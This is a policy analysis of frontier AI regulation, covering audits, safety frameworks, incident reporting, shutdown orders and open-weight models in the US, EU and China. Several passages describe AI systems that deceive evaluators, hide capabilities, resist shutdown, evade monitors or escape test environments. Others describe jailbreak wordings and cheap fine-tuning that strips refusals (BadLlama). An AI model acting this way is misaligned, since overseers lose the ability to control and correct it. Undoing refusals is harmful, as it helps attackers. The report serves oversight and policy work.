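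Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access as well. In METR's pilot, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In the later Anthropic study, according to Mother Jones, the company withheld the most important evidence from publication because it could have helped competitors. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to keep evidence from the public, but a much weaker one to keep it from a regulator bound to secrecy. A law could give government evaluators the full evidence and let them publish only their conclusions, but the government would need to hire enough evaluators while competing with developers that pay far more.

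## Safety frameworks, disclosure and independent audits

Most American laws on frontier models let the developer decide whether to release a model, so the state needs far fewer evaluators of its own. The developer must publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how it will make that decision and ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will apply. It must also report what it did for each model. One recent law also requires an independent audit.

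### From a promise to an audit

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to hold back any model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts at the simulated attack on a hospital network until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. A new model succeeds in 8%. The developer hires the testers, fixes the weaknesses they find and releases the model with a report that gives the 8% figure and describes the fixes. Later a third-party auditor, an organisation independent of the developer, compares the report with the test logs and the testers' findings.

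The auditor can check compliance because the framework sets a numerical threshold for outside testing, in this case 5%. If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, almost any conduct would comply. But the developer wrote the rule and can change it, and nobody has to decide whether the threshold is safe. If the developer raises it to 10% shortly before the launch, it can release the same model without outside testers, and the auditor will find that it followed its framework.

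The International AI Safety Report found that developers' safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Two developers can therefore both follow their frameworks, yet one can release a much more dangerous model than the other.

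### California's framework law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

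The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. No clause sets a maximum acceptable risk or requires a developer to hire an outside assessor.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

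The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest that these duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A single fine would matter little to the richest developers, though several violations could add up. Because the fine applies to broken promises, it also gives developers a reason to promise less, for example by writing that they "may" commission outside tests instead of that they "will".

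SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's investigation. Other employees who notice the same problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

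A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Read literally, this rule would let the developer in the hospital example raise its threshold, release the model and publish the change four weeks later.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10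 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. The act gives it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The office might use it to specify what a good framework contains, without waiting for the legislature.

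Illinois went further by including audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, unusual support for a law that the Trump administration opposed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that campaigners had also wanted audits in the two earlier laws, but that neither final version included them.

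| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

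*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit, for which the developer hires an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The audit report must explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

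The act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor will have to check whether it did. Levi and colleagues mention no duty to judge whether the framework was adequate. An Illinois auditor might therefore fault a developer for skipping a test that its framework promised, but not for leaving the test out of the framework.

Other legislators have proposed similar checks. In May 2026 a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) proposed third-party verification of compliance with the RAISE Act. Two California measures concerned the audit profession. The June 2026 version of SB 813 dealt with a state commission on AI standards and safety. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted that the state had not yet enacted any of several proposals for independent AI audits.

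The other measure, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state. An early draft that LegiPlex reproduces requires enrolled auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for someone else to judge whether they meet industry best practice. An auditor's report must give the audited company the results and explain how to meet accepted standards. A public register of this kind would help developers in Illinois, who have to find a competent auditor without an official list.

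### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress had not passed an audit requirement by mid-November 2026. The leading proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports, and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. A federal requirement would apply to developers nationwide, whatever their state had enacted.

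On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The board committee goes beyond SB 53, which requires only "internal governance practices" and lets each company decide what form these take. The accord also includes Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

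Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force, so no authority can fine a signatory that appoints a friendly auditor or none. The accord may still make a federal law easier to pass, because six companies that have publicly accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable.

### The European code of practice

Providers can show that they comply with the European Union's binding AI Act by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that other providers have to show compliance in some other way.

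Signatories that make models with systemic risk must keep a safety and security framework and assess it at least once a year. They must send each update to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models, within five business days. A changelog must state how and why the framework changed. Signatories also give the office a report on each model that includes their reasons for releasing it. The office can therefore compare an old framework with a new one much sooner than California's public can.

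The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so the maximum European fine is far larger than the American ones.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code all deal with models that a company uses internally. This matters because Anthropic used Mythos Preview, the model that completed the British institute's simulated attack, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A company that sends California a summary every three months could use and then release a model between two summaries. Under the better rule proposed in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a developer would write a new report, with an argument that the model is safe to use, whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

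### Chinese commitments and frameworks

Chinese developers have no binding duty to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. In voluntary commitments signed in December 2024, 17 companies promised to be more open about their safety practices.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a model for such a framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses red lines and yellow lines. A red line marks an intolerable level of risk, at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. A yellow line is an early warning, much like the thresholds that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should restrict the release.

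The laboratory has also applied these lines to existing models. In its first technical report, published in July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, among others. It adds tests for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones.

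This is an outside check of Chinese models, with clearer consequences than many company frameworks have. But a developer can release a model whatever zone the laboratory puts it in.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has more official weight but is also only guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, released in September 2024, as a toolbox for later rules. Version 2.0, released a year later, explored ways of grading risks and added more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and deployers should check external tools for security flaws.

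Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026 and covers loss of control in much more depth. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that it warns of models that obtain permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), from the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that it also warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and of escape from isolated test environments. These concerns are close to those of the IDAIS signatories, but the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most capable models.

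The binding part of the Chinese system is still the filing procedure, which focuses on content. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that if China's leaders came to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a comparable threat, this existing procedure would give them a better starting point than the United States had.

### What Chinese developers publish

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a study by the American research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), found that Chinese developers had published safety results before or at launch for only nine of 857 model releases. Several news outlets reported the figure in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the study covers releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by nine developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot,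 Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

The researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical papers for specific safety results about named models. They counted figures on harmful output, privacy, refusals, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that the company had tested the model.

| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
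| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result published only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first row includes the second and third, which leaves six results whose timing the press reports do not explain. The reports also do not account for 13 releases that have neither a matched result nor a finding that nothing was disclosed. When results came late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349, according to SecurityLab. It also reports that only four of the nine launch documents dealt with the model's behaviour, and only three included tests for cyberattack or biological capabilities. Most of what the nine developers published therefore barely qualifies as risk assessment.

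The 1.1% figure overstates the problem in one respect, because developers often release a model in many sizes and SemiAnalysis did not apply a result for the main model to its other versions. The 857 releases also include 116 research models. Counting model families instead of releases can change the percentage greatly. In a hypothetical case where all the releases belonged to 100 families and each of the 31 results concerned a different family, the share with a published result would be 31%. The study gives no comparable figure for American developers. It also counts only published results, and companies may have run many more tests privately.

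No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding doesn't depend on how many small versions a company released.

An earlier comparison, the Future of Life Institute's safety index of December 2025, found a similar gap in frameworks. A panel of independent experts graded eight companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, and all three received grades in the D range, as reported in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The best American company received only about a C. The reviewers also praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reports, which they thought gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some points than Western ones.

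Publication in China also depends on what the authorities permit. Z.ai published a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model and said they were all already public. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, it later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. A law requiring Chinese developers to disclose more would have to be consistent with the rules that restrict what they may disclose.

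### How developers revise their frameworks

Western companies publish more, but they also change what they have promised. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had revised theirs, and he traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of a duty or the consequence of a test result.

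For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change. His strict standard required the account to identify the change and its direction, while his lenient standard required it only to mention the type of commitment affected.

| Revision | Material changes | Not identified, strict standard | Not identified, lenient standard |
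|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| All eight revisions with an account | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI published no account at all of its four revisions. Across all twelve, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also announced these less often. Under the strict standard, readers could not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

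The wording of a threshold affects how easily an auditor can check it. Google DeepMind's earlier threshold for AI research referred to substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The company's announcement of the new version said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new threshold compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no multiple. An auditor could have measured a doubling, but would now have to decide what "substantially" means.

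There are reasons to be cautious about Zhu's numbers. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote two of the eight frameworks that came with an account of their changes. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. They agreed with Zhu much more about which changes the account left out entirely, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. Weakening a commitment also isn't always a mistake, since a developer may learn that a safeguard was useless.

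His remedy is simple and would take little effort. Developers would have to list every material change and its direction, or publish a redline, a copy that marks all the edits. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. California requires developers to explain why a framework changed, but they can do so without mentioning most of the individual changes.

### Arguments about audits

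An auditor who receives only the current framework will treat it as the normal standard, even if earlier changes weakened it. To check conduct properly, auditors also need old versions, test logs, records of release decisions and interviews with staff. Access to the finished model helps very little in finding out whether managers overruled a safety team. Illinois keeps confidential details out of the public report through redactions, but readers have to trust the auditor's judgement about what was left out.

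"Audit" can mean a review of one system over a few weeks or continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. The two differ greatly in cost and in what they can prove. If a statute lets developers choose, most will probably prefer the shorter review.

A similar concern is that in Illinois the developer chooses and hires its auditor, who therefore risks losing a client by writing a harsh report. Financial audits have the same problem. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Congress responded by restricting consulting by auditors, making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and creating a public body to inspect audit firms. The White House accord includes a board committee, but so far no public body inspects AI auditors.

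A state could instead collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency divide the cost of running the act among large developers, so the state would only have to extend that arrangement. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 44 person-weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, an audit of that size would cost $440,000, or less than 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million.

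Finding enough auditors looks easier than finding enough people to test every model, because few companies meet the revenue threshold. Ten audits of that length would need about ten full-time specialists, and about 29 would be enough even if a full audit took three times as long. But accounting firms have few experts on frontier models, and groups such as METR, which do have them, have little experience of formal audits. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* presents who will do the audits as the main question the statute leaves unanswered.

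Auditors also have no settled standard to apply. Illinois refers them to "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts, but the International AI Safety Report found no standardised external audits of safety frameworks. If a developer promises "regular" tests of "major" models in its framework, one auditor may accept two tests a year and another may demand a test before every release. They could reach opposite conclusions about whether the developer had "substantially" complied, and both could defend them. Legislators who want comparable audits will need to fund standards for auditing safety frameworks before 2028, or the first few auditors will set them through their own practice.

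### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Supporters of disclosure argue that others can act on a promise once it is published. Employees can compare it with what their managers do, customers can ask about it and, in California, the attorney general can sue over it. California's legislature found that voluntary reports had not been consistent enough to protect the public.

Critics answer that a developer can satisfy such laws by describing weak safeguards accurately. Zhu's data give this argument some support. Under the strict standard, readers could not identify 60% of the material changes in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but they give no sign that it made developers more open about their changes.

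One of xAI's revisions, in June 2026, made 44 material changes. By then, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a justification for any "material modification". Whether xAI broke the law depends on its revenue in the previous year and on the meaning of that term, which SB 53 does not define.

All of this evidence concerns documents, so it cannot show whether having to publish a framework led developers to run more tests, delay more releases or protect their models better. Auditors could measure this by counting how often a test result led each company to delay a release or add a safeguard. If Illinois included these counts in the public summaries from 2028, researchers could see for the first time whether frameworks affect release decisions.

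## Incident reports, emergency response and shutdown orders

An audit covers what a developer did over the past year. If a model starts helping criminals break into hospitals this week, someone has to notify the authorities and someone has to judge how serious it is. An official then needs the power to make the developer act and a rule for lifting the order. American and European lawmakers have worked mostly on reporting. China's emergency system covers every step, but officials have used it mainly for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics, and AI was added recently.

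### How fast developers must report

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares most of the deadlines below. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, the European code is voluntary, and the last row describes a bill that has not become law.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
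| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | "Covered incidents" | 15 days |

California's 24-hour reporting deadline applies only when someone is in immediate physical danger, so it is not always the strictest. A model that copies its own weights to an outside server might not put anyone in such danger, and regulators in New York would probably learn of it before those in California.

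The developer is the first to decide whether an event is an incident and which deadline applies. Under the federal bill, the 15 days begin when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that monitors its service poorly gets a later deadline. Fifteen days is also too long for emergencies, since the government may need to issue an order well before the report is due.

### How AI entered China's emergency system

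China's Emergency Response Law covers four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for danger and issuing warnings, containing the emergency and rescuing people, and rebuilding. According to the legislature's official reports on its 2024 revision of the law, the State Council (China's cabinet) or a department it names sets the standards for grading a response, and local governments set the response levels in their own emergency plans. The drafters added a ban on telling others to delay, falsify or conceal reports. Officials must stop emergency measures once the danger is under control, and a late change to the draft required them to announce publicly that the response is over.

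AI entered this system through planning documents. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents among the areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They may be right, but the list also includes network data security, where most incidents cause no deaths, so AI's inclusion is weak evidence of how severe an accident officials expect.

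The laws have changed much less. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. AI Safety in China points out that the law's new AI article is in a chapter on what the state will promote and creates no new duties for developers.

A Standing Committee decision changed the Emergency Response Law again on 6 November 2026. A duty in Article 29 that applied to government departments at or above the county level now applies only at or above the provincial level. The decision also amends fourteen other laws, mostly to adjust planning duties or update references to a new environmental code, and none of the changes mentions AI. In May 2026, the cabinet approved a five-year plan for the emergency system that emphasises early warning and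 prevention, but the news agency etnet's account of the meeting does not mention AI either.

### The TC260 guidelines

The most detailed Chinese text on AI emergencies is a set of practice guidelines for generative AI service providers, which TC260 issued in September 2025. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident: content incidents (harmful or illegal output), data incidents (such as leaks and tampering), and cyberattacks (such as attempts to alter a model or overload its service). Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, which TC260 took from an existing national standard.

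The guidelines grade severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. There are four levels:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
| 4 | General | |

A provider should set up an incident response team, train it, run drills and monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time. When an incident occurs, the team classifies it, starts the matching plan and contains the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. The team notifies the regulator of significant incidents and reviews its performance afterwards.

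These are sensible procedures for a company that has never handled an AI emergency, but the guidelines contain very little on frontier risks. They briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks and, according to AI Safety in China, do not cover loss of control or other dangerous misuse. The grading is also a problem because all three criteria measure damage. If a model evaded its monitoring and copied itself to another server without causing damage, a response team could in good faith give the incident the lowest level.

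### A proposal to connect safety frameworks to the four phases

Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, Britain and the United States, want to fill this gap with the safety frameworks that Western developers already publish. They first circulated the paper in October 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The paper defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. It compares its approach to building codes that prevent fires, and says much less about how to respond once a catastrophe has begun.

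In their scheme a framework does the work of the first two phases. The developer prepares by naming dangerous capabilities and choosing a safeguard for each, then watches for danger by testing its models at set intervals, much as an earthquake agency watches its seismographs. They add measures for all four phases:

| Phase | Developers | Authorities and others |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Adopt a framework; share news of threats and weaknesses with other developers | Open a direct channel for incident reports; help develop standard tests |
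| Monitoring and early warning | Test regularly; watch for suspicious requests | Work with computing providers to look for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Fix the fault; restrict access for the public and staff; report the incident | Computing providers cut off hardware; outside experts help with repairs |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise the framework; rehearse past incidents | Take part in the rehearsals |

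The regular tests would include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with the tools they already have.

For example, a developer's model might complete 10 steps of the British institute's 32-step network attack. At that point, before any warning, the developer could write into its framework that a model reaching step 20 will be available only to vetted customers and that its weights will get stronger protection. When a later model reaches step 20, the developer treats the result as a warning, applies both safeguards immediately and informs the regulator. Because the response was planned in advance, managers do not have to invent one under pressure from a launch date. If someone still misuses the model, the developer restricts access further, reports the incident and later investigates why the safeguards failed.

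Zhang and colleagues would make this binding by extending the filing procedure for generative AI. A provider would have to file a framework with several thresholds above the current model's abilities. Its safety assessment would also have to cover catastrophic risks, perhaps using Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. The regulator could let developers choose the thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds and safeguards itself. Another option is to put the duty in a future AI law, which would give it a firmer legal basis than a standard.

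The proposal is practical because providers already file documents and officials already read them. But filing applies only to services offered to the public, so a warning about a model that a company uses internally would need a separate rule. Zhang and colleagues admit that frameworks work best against risks that someone has thought to test for, and depend on good thresholds and on companies keeping their commitments. On the last point, they report that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had published a framework, nor had five of the other seventeen signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to put such promises into law.

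Not everyone in China gives these risks the same priority. A November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as summarised by AI Safety in China, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, with possible harm that was very severe but unlikely in the near term. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of its model law, wants the state to prepare further. He proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

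### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsors' draft of 13 July, contains a similar power in much more detail. It would require a covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop its system from answering requests, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The company would carry out any order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers.

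The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The draft names four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
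- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate, so the secretary could first tell the company to slow the system, disable one capability or return to an earlier version. The company would preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance.

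A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so defying an emergency order would cost it far more than the system brings in. A company that earned $100 million a day from its system could pay the maximum fine and keep four-fifths of that revenue, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order matters more than the fine for a company of that size.

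The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an event like the Hugging Face breach would probably not trigger the emergency power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The sponsors cited that breach when they introduced the bill, but they had not drafted the exclusion in response to it. The draft predates the first public disclosure of the breach by three days, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

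The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ends when a system escapes from that environment. The developer could reply that the event was still "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment. Developers could then provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report every result, but an escape would count as an incident.

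Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce the bill as a member of the new Democratic House leadership.

### A model that helps attackers after release

Suppose a developer offers a model through its own website, and in every test the model refuses to write attack code. Three weeks after launch, users find a wording that gets around the refusals, and a gang uses the model to attack several hospitals. Tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology suggest this is plausible. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts across 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

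While the developer hosts the model, it can read the suspicious requests, close the gang's accounts, block the new wording or replace the model with an earlier version. TC260's guidelines classify sharing attack techniques as a content incident, so a Chinese provider could start its emergency plan after the first confirmed case. A Californian developer would have 24 hours to report if the attacks put patients in imminent danger.

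The emergency power in the American bill might become available too late. If the attacks had killed two people and caused $30 million in damage, they would be well below both damage thresholds. The secretary could instead call the case a loss of control, because the developer never intended the model to pursue the gang's goals. A court might well reject that reading, since it would make almost any crime committed with a model a loss of control.

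If the developer publishes the weights two months later, before anyone has noticed the attacks, it will no longer see what people ask the model to do. It will probably learn of the problem from a victim, a researcher or the police. An order could close the hosted service but would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded. The bill might not cover a developer that offered its model only by publishing the weights, because the bill's definition refers to programming interfaces, hosted services and "similar" mechanisms. The bill does require the department to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions each year.

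Once a model's weights are published, an emergency response has to focus on the people who run the model and the people it could harm. Authorities can warn hospitals, restrict the model's use in the public sector and ask hosting companies to remove it. Chinese authorities took similar steps in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, the national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misread instructions and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. These steps protect cautious users from a faulty tool, but they would do little to stop a gang that wants the tool because it is dangerous.

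### False alarms, abuse and silence

Even a good monitoring system will produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. A service might receive 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 100,900 alarms, and only 900 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, will be real. A developer can use such alarms to decide which accounts to examine, but neither the developer nor the state should shut down a service because of alarms alone.

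An unnecessary or overly broad shutdown harms customers who did nothing wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that when American export controls on foreign users of Anthropic's models began on 12 June 2026, the company suspended two models for every customer because it could not check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. This is a fairly strong argument for making developers build finer controls in advance, as the bill would, because an official can order a narrow restriction only if the company can carry it out.

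Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials' shutdown power would be "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He also expects companies to do the minimum the rule requires and stop competing on safety.

The second prediction is speculative, but the risk of abuse is real. "Concealment" and "a goal not intended" could describe many ordinary software faults, and the official who issues an order also hears the first appeal. The American draft requires a report to Congress after every order, but it sets no expiry date for orders and no test for restoring service. China's general emergency law, as written, is better on this point because it specifies when officials should stop. The American draft could be changed so that an order lapses after two weeks unless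 the secretary shows that the danger continues. The company would then have to prove only that its repair works, and would not have to persuade an official to admit a mistake.

Under-reporting is harder to prevent because the developer often holds the only evidence. A report can lead to bad publicity, a fine or a shutdown order, and to avoid these a company can call the event a test or grade it as minor. To make companies less afraid to report, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The American bill would exempt non-public information in reports from freedom-of-information requests and let the secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. These protections make reporting less risky, but a company that expects nobody to find out about an incident still has little reason to report it. Authorities can change that expectation by also collecting reports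 from hospitals, cloud companies and the developer's own staff.

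## Rules for models whose weights are published

Shutdown orders, usage monitoring and safety updates depend on a company that runs the model. They don't reach copies that other people make of published weights, so a state that wants to prevent harm from an open-weight model has to act before release.

### Why open weights are hard to regulate

A chatbot refuses dangerous requests mainly because its developer trained it to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can reverse that training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

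The computation needed is small even for the largest models. Suppose someone can undo the refusals of the 2.4-trillion-parameter example model with 10 million tokens of further training. With its 95 billion active parameters, the sum is:

C = 6 × (95 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP

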